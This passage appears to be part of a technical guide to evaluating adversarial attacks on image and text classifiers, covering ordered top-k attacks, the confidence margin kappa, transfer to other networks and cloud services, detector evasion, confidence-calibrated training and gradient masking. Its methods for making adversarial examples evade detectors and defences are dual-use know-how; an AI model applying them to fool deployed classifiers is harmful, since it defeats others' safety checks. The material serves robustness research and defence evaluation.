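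RisingAttacK's 57.1% success rate on ViT-B with five targets is odd, because it reached 99.4% with ten. The top-5 lists were the first five entries of the top-10 lists, so nearly every successful top-10 example also met the top-5 criterion. The low figure must come from how the attack searched, not from the difficulty of the task. An evaluator who uses nested lists can find such failures by scoring the examples made for a larger k against the criterion for a smaller k.

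This case also shows a weakness in the paper's summary score, which multiplies the ratio of the two attacks' success rates by the average ratio of the sizes of their changes to the images. Any score above 1 counts as a win for RisingAttacK. It scores 1.76 on ViT-B with five targets, even though it failed on over 40% of attempts and QuadAttacK failed on almost none. Paniagua and colleagues warn that sizes are comparable only when success rates are similar.

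Limiting both attacks to 60 steps doesn't equalize their running time here either. On ResNet-50, RisingAttacK was faster than QuadAttacK with five targets, at 1.8 seconds per image compared with 4.5, but slower with 30, at 17.0 seconds compared with 3.4. On ViT-B with 30 targets, it took 43.4 seconds and QuadAttacK took 5.2. Paniagua and colleagues blame the way their software computes the Jacobian. Because of the step limit, the results don't show what QuadAttacK could have done with as much time as RisingAttacK.

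Success rates from different papers are also hard to combine. QuadAttacK, with 20 targets and 60 steps on ResNet-50, succeeded on 25.5% of attempts in the 2023 paper and 83.4% in the 2025 one. The papers used different trained copies of the network, and the earlier one started the attack from a little random noise instead of the clean image. Either difference might have contributed to the gap.

For ordered lists, "best case" and "worst case" cover only the lists tested. With 1,000 classes, each image has about 985 trillion possible ordered lists of five wrong classes, too many to try. Paniagua and colleagues tested five random lists per image. For RisingAttacK with 30 targets on ResNet-50, the best-case success rate was 87.7% and the worst-case rate was 39.0%.

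### Stopping at place k + 1

The constraint does not restrict the order of the classes below the top k. Zhang and Wu acknowledge that the extended Carlini-Wagner loss can leave the true label just below the targets. After a top-5 attack, a system that uses the top five predictions would no longer receive the true label, but one that uses the top ten would probably still receive it.

The same can happen with QuadAttacK, because it looks for the nearest features that satisfy the constraint. If the true label was the strongest class at the start, the nearest solution may put it only 0.2 logits below the last target. The last target's confidence would then be 22% higher than the true label's, and a slight disturbance could bring the true label back into the top k.

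Distillation aims for a much wider gap, since its desired probability for the fifth target is over 6,000 times that of the true label. However, it also penalises large changes to the image, so the actual gap may be much smaller. All four papers report only success rate and size of change for their ordered attacks, which don't show how far the true label falls. An evaluator should record the true label's rank and confidence after each success, and set k to at least the number of predictions the system uses. On CIFAR-10, a successful ordered top-9 attack would put the true label last.

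### The cost in image change

Dictating more of the ranking requires a larger change. These are Zhang and Wu's average-case results for ResNet-50 in the 9×1000 setting:

| Targets (k) | Extended Carlini-Wagner: success | L2 change | Distillation: success | L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.52 | 100% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.91 | 100% | 0.70 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.16 | 100% | 1.35 |
| 10 | 64.5% | 5.99 | 98.4% | 3.45 |

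Going from one target to five roughly triples the size of the change with distillation and quadruples it with the extended Carlini-Wagner loss. Zhang and Wu found that both methods mostly failed with 20 or more targets.

Whether these changes count as small depends on the norm. The L2 change in Distillation's top-10 examples is 3.45, about a quarter of the 14.2 for the PGD examples in the same table. But the top-10 examples have a larger average L-infinity change, 0.081 compared with 0.063 for PGD.

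### Ordered attacks on defended classifiers

None of these four papers attacked a defended classifier, such as an adversarially trained network. Paniagua and colleagues suggest using the singular vectors to find the directions in which a network is most vulnerable, then training it to resist changes in those directions, but they leave this for future work.

After 60 steps, RisingAttacK's average L-infinity change was below the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 (about 0.016) on all four undefended networks with five targets, and above it on all four with ten. Adversarial training makes even a single wrong label harder to produce within the budget, so an ordered top-10 attack would probably fail on most images. However, these attacks minimise the L2 size, and one designed for an L-infinity budget might succeed on more images.

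An evaluator trying ordered attacks on a defended classifier should start with two or three targets and count any change above the budget as a failure. If the success rate is close to zero, an untargeted attack that succeeds when the true label leaves the top k will probably distinguish the methods better, because any k wrong classes can take the top k places.

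## Choosing how confident the adversarial example should be

An ordered attack sets which classes rank highest. An attacker can also set how far the first class must lead the others, and so how confident the classifier becomes in its mistake. A wider lead usually helps an adversarial example fool other networks, but it requires a larger change to the image. Some detectors catch high-confidence mistakes more easily, while others mainly catch low-confidence ones.

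### The parameter κ

In Carlini and Wagner's attack, the parameter κ (kappa) sets the required lead. The full form of the function f is:

f(x′) = max( highest logit among the other classes − z(target), −κ )

Suppose the target class has a logit of 4 and its strongest rival has 3. The rival's logit minus the target's is −1. If κ is 0, f is at its floor of 0, and the attack works only to shrink the change to the image. If κ is 2, f is −1 and can still fall to −2, so the attack keeps widening the target's lead until it reaches 2. The hinge described in the section on losses is the case where κ is 0.

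Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, call adversarial examples low-confidence when κ is 0 and high-confidence as κ grows. A well-run attack ends with a margin close to κ.

With two classes, the margin m determines the target's confidence exactly:

p(target) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

Margins of 0, 2 and 5 give confidences of 0.50, 0.88 and 0.99. With more classes, the margin only fixes the ratio between the target's confidence and the runner-up's, which is eᵐ. The target's own confidence also depends on how much the remaining classes share between them:

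| Margin | Two classes | Ten classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.001 to 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.45 to 0.88 | 0.007 to 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.94 to 0.99 | 0.13 to 0.99 |

The lower figure in each range applies when all the other classes tie for second place, and the upper figure applies when only one other class has a non-negligible probability. On ImageNet, a margin of 5 therefore doesn't guarantee a high-confidence misclassification.

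### A stopping rule for any attack

Other attacks have no κ, but an evaluator can set their confidence by changing when they stop. Li, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics*, accepted an altered image only once the wrong class led by more than a chosen margin. If the attack ran out of steps first, they recorded a failure. They applied the rule to PGD and to iterative FGSM with and without momentum. They also applied it to Carlini and Wagner's attack, because a standard implementation did not always reach the margin set by κ.

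They first considered the simpler method of letting each attack run until the image had changed by a fixed amount. This gave poor control, because the boundary between the classes is so intricate that a larger change doesn't always produce a stronger adversarial example.

Li and colleagues worked with two classes, so the only alternative to the wrong class was the true label. With more classes, an untargeted attack could require the wrong class to lead either the true label or every other class. Suppose that two wrong classes have logits of 6 and 5.9 and the true label has 1. The predicted class leads the true label by 5 but the other wrong class by only 0.1, and its confidence is 0.52. The lead over the true label matters if a disturbance might restore the correct answer, while the lead over every class matters if the system checks the confidence of its predictions.

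The evaluator doesn't need the rule for a fixed-budget attack that always uses all its steps. They can save the final logits and count how many images reach each margin, which gives a curve of success rate against margin from one run. A minimum-norm attack needs a separate run for each κ.

### The same margin on different networks

The scale of the logits affects margins as well as confidences. If all of a network's logits become ten times as large, an attack with κ = 5 is equivalent to one with κ = 0.5 before the change.

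Defensive distillation trains a network with its logits divided by a temperature and then removes the division, which makes the logits much larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the absolute logits averaged 5.8 on an undistilled network and 482 on one distilled at a temperature of 100. A margin of 5 that is large for the undistilled network is therefore tiny for the distilled one.

The margin needed can differ greatly between networks, even without a defence. To obtain adversarial examples that worked on other networks, Li and colleagues needed margins of 12 to 13 on one network and 50 to 100 on another that did the same task.

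A value of κ, the required margin, is hard to interpret without comparing it with the same classifier's margins on clean images that it labels correctly. If the median clean margin is 8, setting κ to 8 produces mistakes about as confident as the classifier's usual correct answers, and values well above 8 produce over-confident adversarial examples.

### Transfer to other networks

An adversarial example that barely crosses one network's decision boundary may still be classified correctly by another network, because their boundaries differ slightly. An example further past the first boundary is more likely to cross the second as well.

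Carlini and Wagner tested this on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They trained two networks on separate halves of the training images, made adversarial examples on one and tried them on the other. The transfer rate rose steadily from κ = 0 to κ = 20, where it levelled off near 100%. When the second network was defensively distilled, the rate reached 100% only at κ = 40. They suggest using this transfer test on defences in general, because it doesn't need gradients from the defended network. A defence that fails to stop transfer lets attackers make their examples on an easier network.

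Raising κ helps only up to a point. *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) repeats the test on a distilled MNIST network with 9,000 adversarial examples for each κ. The success rate peaked at κ = 50. At higher κ, it fell for average-case and worst-case targets because the attack often could not reach the required margin even on the undefended source network.

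That result depends on what the evaluator divides by. Suppose an attack on 1,000 images produces 1,000 low-confidence examples, of which 300 transfer, but only 400 high-confidence ones, of which 280 transfer. Moving from low to high confidence raises the transfer rate from 30% to 70% of the examples produced, but lowers it from 30% to 28% of the images attacked. Both rates are useful, but an attacker who wants to know which setting fools the other network more often needs the second.

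On ImageNet, the benefit was smaller. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a study of 18 networks, raising κ only slightly improved the transfer of Carlini and Wagner's attack and lowered its success rate on the source network. Even with a higher κ, the attack transferred less well than iterative FGSM or EAD, an attack that penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes. *TREND* (2020) reports a clearer gain in transfer between κ = 0 and κ = 30, but the changes to the image were also larger in both the L2 and L-infinity norms. It recommends against using DeepFool for transfer attacks, because demanding more confidence would defeat DeepFool's purpose of finding the smallest change.

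#### Forensic networks

Li and colleagues give the most detailed figures. Their networks detect manipulated photographs, such as those that have been resized or passed through a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours. The attacker starts with a manipulated image and tries to get it classified as untouched. All the networks were undefended, and each test used 500 images.

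They measured the size of the change by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. A higher PSNR means a smaller change, and a drop of 20 decibels makes the typical pixel change ten times as large. The table gives the success rate on the second network, followed by the PSNR:

| Task and networks | Required margin | Carlini and Wagner | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median filter, VGGnet to BSnet | 0 | 8.4%, 69.1 dB | 5.4%, 67.5 dB |
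| | 12 | 50.6%, 54.6 dB | 55.0%, 52.0 dB |
| | 13 | 91.2%, 48.1 dB | 94.6%, 45.4 dB |
| Resizing, BSnet to BC+net | 0 | 0.4%, 68.3 dB | 0.4%, 66.9 dB |
| | 50 | 82.4%, 45.9 dB | 65.2%, 42.3 dB |
| | 80 | 85.2%, 39.3 dB | 84.0%, 35.5 dB |
| | 100 | 80.4%, 34.0 dB | 82.8%, 31.6 dB |

An evaluator who tested only at a margin of 0 would conclude that these attacks hardly transfer. In the first comparison, raising the margin from 0 to 13 increased the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack by 83 percentage points and made the typical pixel change about eleven times as large. The typical pixel still changed by only about one level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Half of the gain in success rate came between margins of 12 and 13, so widely spaced test values could miss most of the rise.

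In the second comparison, raising the margin to 100 reduced the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack from 85.2% to 80.4%, a loss of 24 images, even though the change to the image nearly doubled. Li and colleagues suggest that some images moved so far that they crossed the second network's decision boundary twice and ended up with the correct label again. The source network still misclassified them. Between margins of 80 and 100, the success rates of PGD and momentum FGSM also fell slightly, but that of plain iterative FGSM rose slightly.

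A larger margin did not help every pair of networks. The success rate reached only about 20% when the resizing examples were made on BC+net and tried on BSnet. The paper attributes this to gradients that had almost vanished on BC+net.

They also compared the stopping rule with a variant of iterative FGSM that improves transfer by randomly resizing and padding the image at each step. On the median-filter task, the variant reached 86.8% success at 41.4 decibels. Carlini and Wagner's attack at a margin of 13 had a higher success rate and changed the image less. On the resizing task, the variant reached 87.6% at 31.1 decibels, slightly above the best rate for any margin. An evaluator could combine the two methods.

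#### Defended networks

Whether a defence seems to work can also depend on how confident the adversarial examples are. *Defending against Adversarial Attack towards Deep Neural Networks via Collaborative Multi-task Training* (2018) presents a defence that reshapes a network's decision boundaries so that adversarial examples close to them no longer work. High-κ examples made on a substitute network still broke this defence because they were not close to the boundary. The paper therefore adds a detector and tests it at several values of κ.

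### Whether confidence or size causes the transfer

Raising κ also makes the change to the image larger, so the larger change might explain a higher transfer rate. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) examined both κ and the size of the change on four commercial image-recognition services, from Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. They made adversarial examples on their own networks, using 180 combinations of network, training data and attack, and submitted the examples to the services.

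For object classification, the correlation between the average L2 size of the change and the rate of misclassification was above 0.8. To test the role of size directly, the researchers randomly added 0.1 to or subtracted 0.1 from every pixel value, without using gradients, up to 1,000 times per image, until one of their own networks made a mistake. The resulting images fooled Google's service 39.1% of the time, Baidu's 36.7%, Alibaba's 25.4% and Amazon's 16.5%, more than many of the gradient-based attacks achieved with the same L-infinity limit.

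They then compared two measures of confidence on the source network: the logit margin, and the difference between the two highest softmax confidences, which DEEPSEC calls noise tolerance. The softmax difference reliably predicted transfer (p = 0.002), but the logit margin did not (p = 0.303). On the Amazon and Alibaba services, a larger logit margin brought no clear benefit. When κ was raised from 60 to 200, Carlini and Wagner's attack produced roughly a quarter fewer adversarial examples because it ran out of iterations, and transfer to Amazon's service did not improve.

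Mao and colleagues conclude that the softmax difference is the better measure because it depends much less on the scale of the logits. This suits a study that pools examples from many networks, whose logits have different scales. But the softmax difference is almost 1 for any margin above about 5 in a two-class network, so it can't explain the results on forensic networks. In those networks, the confidence was indistinguishable from 1 at a margin of 50, yet in most cases transfer continued to improve as the margin increased further.

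The two studies are compatible if the extra change to the image partly caused the transfer in the forensic tests. Neither study varied confidence while holding the size of the change constant, so their results can't separate the two effects. An evaluator can separate them by plotting the transfer rate against the size of the change. If the points for different values of κ fall on one curve, higher confidence has no effect on transfer beyond that of the larger change.

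The same problem affects comparisons between attacks. Mao and colleagues found that Carlini and Wagner's attack was among the worst at fooling the cloud services, while single-step FGSM was among the best. They set κ to 0 because the other attacks have no such parameter, and they acknowledge that a larger value might suit an attacker better. The ranking therefore applies to low-confidence examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack. Those examples also had much smaller L2 changes than the ones from FGSM.

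### Confidence and detection

*SafetyNet* (Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, 2017) describes a trade-off between high confidence and avoiding detection. Its detector records which units are strongly active in the later layers of a classifier. High-confidence adversarial examples tended to produce more unusual patterns of activity, which made them easier to detect. The DeepFool attack, which stops as soon as the label changes, was harder to detect, but it became much weaker when it had to move the label outside the classifier's original top five.

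They closed this gap with a second check. The system divides the second-highest confidence by the highest and rejects the image if the ratio is above a limit. On CIFAR-10 the limit was 0.25, so the top class needed at least four times the confidence of the runner-up, which is equivalent to a margin of at least 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4. An attack that stops at a margin of 0 will almost always fail such a check, but that is little evidence of how the check would perform against a more confident attack.

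Lu and colleagues therefore tested attacks that tried to fool the classifier and the detector together. They compared SafetyNet with an earlier detector, a small neural network attached to the classifier. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results, where "L0" and "L2" are attacks that limit the number of altered pixels and the L2 size of the change:

| Detector | Attack | Average confidence | Rejected by the confidence check | Wrong and undetected, detector alone | Wrong and undetected, both checks |
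|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyNet | L0 | 74.0% | 43.6% | 19.7% | 9.9% |
| SafetyNet | L2 | 69.4% | 54.0% | 18.7% | 7.3% |
| SafetyNet | DeepFool | 73.7% | 63.2% | 22.0% | 8.3% |
| Earlier detector | L0 | 95.7% | 4.0% | 20.7% | 19.7% |
| Earlier detector | L2 | 96.7% | 5.5% | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| Earlier detector | DeepFool | 73.7% | 63.2% | 96.2% | 35.4% |

For comparison, the average confidence on clean images was 95.5%, and the confidence check rejected 7.2% of them.

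The table suggests that the trade-off comes from the detector and is not a general property of adversarial examples. The classifier labeled examples from the L0 and L2 attacks on the earlier detector about as confidently as it labels clean images, so the confidence check hardly affected them. It was much less confident on examples from the same kinds of attack on SafetyNet, and the check removed about half of those that SafetyNet had missed.

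SafetyNet's low figures may partly reflect the difficulty of attacking it. Lu and colleagues designed the detector to give the attacker almost no gradient, so a gradient-based search can fail even if confident, undetected examples exist.

*Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports a similar pattern for a different detector, which measures how close an image's internal features are to those of the training images. An attack with κ = 0 got past this detector but failed a check on confidence. With κ = 5, none of the adversarial examples got past the detector on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. The paper describes the difficulty of satisfying both checks at once as a limitation of the attack.

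A test at one level of confidence can't show which detector is better. Suppose two detectors each reject 5% of clean images. The first catches 95% of adversarial examples at a margin of 0 and 30% at a margin of 10. The second catches 40% at a margin of 0 and 98% at a margin of 10. The first detector therefore looks better in a test at the low margin and worse in a test at the high one. An attacker who knows the detector and can choose either margin would evade the first detector 70% of the time and the second 60% of the time. These rates could be higher if the attacker chose the better margin for each image separately.

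### Classifiers that reject by confidence

A confidence check is useful only if the classifier is less confident on adversarial examples than on clean images. Ordinary adversarial training makes the check less useful, because it teaches the network to label altered images correctly with high confidence too. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, suspect that this is why it fails to protect against larger changes or other kinds of change than those used in training, since high confidence in one class is hard to extend sensibly to unfamiliar images, while equal confidence in every class is a sensible prediction for any image.

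Their method, CCAT, teaches the network to become unsure as an image moves away from the original. Half of each training batch consists of clean images with their ordinary labels. For the other half, CCAT runs an attack and then sets the desired confidences according to the size of the change:

desired confidences = λ × (1 for the true label, 0 for the rest) + (1 − λ) × (1/K for every class)

λ = (1 − size of the change / budget)^ρ

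K is the number of classes, and ρ was 10 in the experiments. With ten classes, an unaltered image has λ = 1 and a desired confidence of 1 in the true label. When the perturbation is a tenth of the budget, λ is 0.35 and the desired confidence in the true label is 0.41. At half the budget, λ is 0.001, so the desired confidence is about 0.10 for every class. Beyond the budget, λ stays at 0.

After training, the system rejects any image whose highest confidence is below a threshold τ. Stutz and colleagues choose τ using only clean images that the network labels correctly, so that the system keeps at least 99% of them. For CCAT on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, τ was about 0.6.

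#### Scoring with a threshold

The ordinary robust error is 100% minus the robust accuracy. The confidence-thresholded version counts only images that the system would accept:

robust error at τ = (images with an allowed version that gets a wrong label at confidence τ or more) / (images with an allowed version that gets any label at confidence τ or more)

An "allowed version" is the clean image or any change to it within the budget. Suppose 960 of 1,000 test images have an allowed version that passes the threshold, and 384 of those have one that passes with a wrong label. The error is 384/960, or 40%. When τ is 0, every image passes and the measure becomes the ordinary robust error. Unlike SR@N, it covers untargeted attacks, includes mistakes on clean images and leaves out images that have no allowed version that passes the threshold.

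#### Why the attack must raise a wrong class

Against such a classifier, an attack that only lowers confidence in the true label may produce images that the system rejects. Suppose that there are ten classes and the threshold is 0.6, and compare two possible results of an attack:

| Result | True label | Strongest wrong class | Cross-entropy | Lead over the true label, in logits | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
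| First | 0.01 | 0.11 (nine classes tie) | 4.61 | 2.40 | No |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.65 | 1.20 | 0.77 | Yes |

Only the second result has a wrong label with confidence above the threshold. But an attack that maximises either cross-entropy or the strongest wrong class's lead over the true label would select the first. CCAT encourages results like the first, so a standard attack could make the classifier appear very robust.

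Stutz and colleagues therefore maximise the highest confidence in any class except the true label, both during training and when testing. They also changed the attack so that it keeps a step only if the step raises that confidence, and otherwise tries again with a smaller one. The attack starts both from random points and from the unaltered image, and runs for 1,000 iterations, although 200 were enough against ordinary adversarial training.

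The evaluation of confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) used seven attacks with 84 restarts in total, keeping the most confident adversarial example for each image. On SVHN, the best single run gave an error of 23.6% for CCAT, while combining all the runs gave 39.1%. For ordinary adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Relying on the best single run would have overstated CCAT's lead as 28.5 points instead of 16.9. Because the extra runs made so much difference, running more might raise CCAT's error further.

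These are the thresholded errors after combining all the attacks, where lower is better. Ordinary adversarial training also had a threshold and also used half clean images:

| Images and training | Clean images | L-infinity, 0.03 (used in training) | L-infinity, 0.06 | L2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ordinary | 2.5% | 56.0% | 88.4% | 99.4% |
| SVHN, CCAT | 2.1% | 39.1% | 53.1% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 15.5% | 62.7% | 93.7% | 98.4% |
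| CIFAR-10, CCAT | 6.7% | 68.4% | 92.4% | 52.2% |

CCAT did much better than ordinary adversarial training against the L2 attack, which neither method was trained on, and made fewer mistakes on clean CIFAR-10 images. It did slightly worse against the CIFAR-10 attack used in training. TRADES, another form of adversarial training, had an error of only 43.5% against that attack, although its network had about ten times as many weights.

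### When the "wrong" label is right

A high-confidence adversarial example is valid only if the true label still describes the altered image. Demanding more confidence requires a larger change, which increases the risk that the image actually resembles the target class.

Stutz and colleagues describe an extreme case in which two real inputs have different labels but are exactly one budget apart, so an attack on the first can turn it into the second. A classifier that then gives the second label is correct, but the evaluator would count the attack as a success. Ordinary adversarial training pushes the classifier toward high confidence in two different labels at the same point, so even the best possible classifier misclassifies the rarer input. If that input makes up 30% of the data, the error is 30%. A classifier trained with CCAT can classify both correctly, provided that λ is small enough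 at the edge of the budget.

This is usually less of a concern on undefended networks. Carlini and Wagner's attack could make an MNIST network classify an all-black image as any of the ten digits, with no digit recognisable to a person. But even with κ = 0, Carlini and Wagner found visible changes in a few MNIST images, the worst being a 7 that the attack had turned into a 6. An adversarially trained classifier has learned to ignore many of the small changes that fool other networks, so an attacker who wants high confidence may have to draw features that people recognise too.

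To find out, the evaluator should ask people to label the altered images without showing them the originals or telling them which class the attack was aiming for. People should choose from the classifier's classes or answer "can't tell". The set should also include clean images to show how often people disagree without an attack. The evaluator then reports the share of altered images to which most people still give the true label.

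Suppose an attack reaches its target on 90% of images at a low margin and 80% at a high one, and people still choose the true label for 98% of the low-margin successes and 70% of the high-margin ones. If only the successes that people still label correctly count as valid, the attack's success rate falls from 88% of images at the low margin to 56% at the high one. The other 30% of the high-margin successes may not be classifier errors, since people didn't choose the true label for those images either.

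### Running a confidence sweep

No single κ suits every purpose, so an evaluator should test several and show what each one costs:

1. Record the classifier's margins on clean images that it labels correctly. Choose test margins of 0, about half the median clean margin, the median and a value near the top of the range. For a transfer attack, use the source network's margins.
2. Run every attack at each margin with the same images, targets and limit on computation. Count an image as a failure at that margin if the attack doesn't reach it, but also record whether the label changed.
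3. Repeat the highest margins with more iterations. If the success rate rises, the limit on computation caused some of the failures.
4. For each margin, calculate the success rate over all attacked images, the median size of the change, the transfer rate if it matters, and the share that the detector catches at a fixed false-positive rate.
5. Ask people to label a sample of the successes at each margin, especially if the classifier is adversarially trained.

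The evaluator can then plot success, size and detection against the margin, one above the other. If the success rate or the detection rate changes sharply between two neighbouring margins, as with the jump between 12 and 13 on the forensic network, more values between them are worth testing.

When the attacker has full access and the system uses only the predicted label, the evaluation should report the result at a margin of 0, because extra confidence only makes the change to the image larger. For a system that rejects uncertain images, the margin should be based on its rejection threshold. For a detector, the main result should be the share of images on which the attack evades it at one or more of the tested margins.

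## Checking that a low success rate is not a failed attack

A low success rate may mean that the classifier is robust, or that the attack missed adversarial examples within the budget. Attacks often miss adversarial examples because of gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless to the attacker without removing the examples.

### How confidence alone can stop an attack

A classifier can mask its gradients just by being extremely confident. Suppose that it gives three classes logits of 2, 0.5 and −1, and that the first class is the true label. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number never changes their order, so every image keeps its label and exactly the same adversarial examples exist. But the cross-entropy gradient shrinks to nothing:

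| Multiplier | Logits | Confidence in true label | Cross-entropy gradient on the three logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 0.5, −1 | 0.79 | −0.21, 0.18, 0.04 |
| 10 | 20, 5, −10 | 0.9999997 | −3 × 10⁻⁷, 3 × 10⁻⁷, 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 100 | 200, 50, −100 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

In the last row, exact arithmetic would give the second class a confidence of about 7 × 10⁻⁶⁶. Networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, which can't represent positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero and the gradient becomes zero too. PGD moves each pixel according to the sign of its gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so the image never changes. With a multiplier of 10, PGD may still work, because it uses only the gradient's sign, not its size.

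Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a defended CIFAR-10 classifier. Nearly every entry of its gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy had little effect. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss made the attack much more effective.

Undefended networks can have the same fault. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studies classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. A ResNet-20's gradient was zero for one mark, with logits of 49.2 and −48.6, but not for a similar-looking mark, with logits of 18.5 and −18.1. When the network was trained only on clearly filled or clearly empty bubbles, the gradient was zero at PGD's first step for all 1,000 test images. Starting from a random point does not reliably fix this, because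 the gradient can be zero there too.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation is the best-known historical case of a low success rate that came from failed attacks. It leaves a network with the very large logits described in the section on confidence. These can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, which explains how existing attacks could fail even though adversarial examples still existed. Carlini and Wagner's attack compares the logits directly, so it still had a usable gradient. An attacker could also have recovered a usable gradient by dividing the logits by the training temperature before applying softmax.

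### Extreme confidence in text classifiers

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, measured how much false robustness this effect can create. They attacked text classifiers by changing words or characters instead of pixels. But these attacks also rely on how the classifier's confidence responds to a change, so extreme confidence disrupts them in much the same way.

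One experiment used two altered copies of a network that classifies film reviews. The first copy divided the logits by a very small temperature, which made it overconfident. The second divided them by a very large temperature, which left its average confidence at 50.00007%, barely above chance. Both copies gave every review the same label as the original network. A separate network became overconfident during training because its adversarial training method, DDi-AT, normalised the gradients.

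Raina and colleagues then tried two remedies. In the simpler one, calibration, the attacker uses labelled clean examples to find the temperature at which the confidences best fit the labels. The attacker divides the logits by that temperature, attacks the rescaled classifier and tries the resulting examples on the unmodified one. The slower remedy searches for the temperature at which the attack itself does the most damage. These are the accuracies under DeepWordBug, an attack that alters characters:

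| Classifier | Ordinary attack | After calibration | After temperature search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.1% | not needed | not needed |
| Overconfident copy | 65.6% | 21.6% | 21.1% |
| Underconfident copy | 32.2% | 31.5% | 22.0% |
| DDi-AT | 66.7% | 22.9% | 22.3% |

The overconfident copy appeared more than three times as robust as the original, although the two always predict the same label. Calibration removed nearly all of this false gain but helped little with the underconfident copy, which needed the search. Raina and colleagues recommend at least calibrating the temperature in every robustness evaluation. The advice also makes sense for image classifiers, since Croce and Hein's rescaling test worked on one, but the size of the effect may differ.

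### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Croce and Hein's solution is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which the attacker tries to increase:

DLR = (z(strongest wrong class) − z(true)) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

With logits of 2, 0.5 and −1, the loss is −1.5/3, or −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −150/300, which is still −0.5. The multiplier cancels for every image, so the gradient with respect to the pixels is also unchanged. Adding a constant to all the logits has no effect either, because the formula uses only the differences between them.

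The numerator of the DLR loss is the logit margin. Using the margin alone as the loss also avoids the vanishing softmax gradient, but its value grows with the logits, and Croce and Hein warn that extreme scaling could in principle disrupt it. Across the models they tested with an L-infinity budget, the margin loss was up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR and at most 5 points better.

A targeted version replaces the strongest wrong class with the target, and the third-highest logit with the average of the third- and fourth-highest. Without the second change, the loss would always be −1 when the true label ranked first and the target third.

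The DLR loss needs at least three classes, so for two-class ballots *Busting the Paper Ballot* dropped the denominator and used only the margin between the two logits. This was enough to overcome the zero gradients.

The choice of attack loss still matters for new defences. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) describes a training method whose models strongly resisted standard gradient attacks but lost almost all their accuracy under APGD with DLR. Adding more terms to the training loss restored some of that accuracy.

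### What each part of AutoAttack adds

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as a success if any of them fools the classifier:

- APGD with cross-entropy is an untargeted white-box attack. It halves its step size when progress stalls and returns to the best point found so far.
- APGD with the targeted DLR loss tries the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image. It withstands changes in logit scale and often finds wrong labels that an untargeted attack misses. On one CIFAR-10 model, the untargeted version left an accuracy of 48.41% even with five restarts, and the targeted version left 35.93%.
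- FAB is a minimum-norm attack that looks for the nearest boundary with each of nine target classes. It uses gradients of the logits, so it can work when cross-entropy gradients vanish.
- Square Attack changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It needs only the classifier's scores, so useless gradients don't affect it.

Croce and Hein tested 49 non-random defended models. AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, and by more than 10 points for 13. The CIFAR-10 results below, with budgets of about 8/255, show why the attacks complement each other. The table identifies two of the defences by the groups that built them.

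| Defence | Clean accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Atzmon and colleagues, 2019 | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Pang and colleagues, 2020 | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
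| k-winners-take-all, 2020 | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

On the adversarially trained model, the results of the three gradient-based attacks are within half a percentage point of each other. On the model from Pang and colleagues, the attack using the cross-entropy loss barely lowers accuracy, while the one using the DLR loss reduces it to zero. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are kept, so the gradient poorly predicts the effect of the next step. FAB had no success against this defence, while Square was the most successful single attack.

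Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025), in *Less Is More?*, measured what each attack contributes when all four run in order. They used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and an L-infinity budget of 8/255. These are the cumulative success rates, which divide by all images and seem to include those that the classifier got wrong from the start:

| Classifier | APGD, cross-entropy | Adding targeted DLR | Adding FAB | Adding Square |
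|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, adversarially trained | 28.6% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 32.2% |
| PreActResNet-18, adversarially trained | 38.8% | 41.4% | 41.4% | 41.4% |
| XCiT-L12, adversarially trained | 40.3% | 41.8% | 41.9% | 41.9% |
| ResNet-18, k-winners-take-all | 64.3% | 75.6% | 75.6% | 86.5% |

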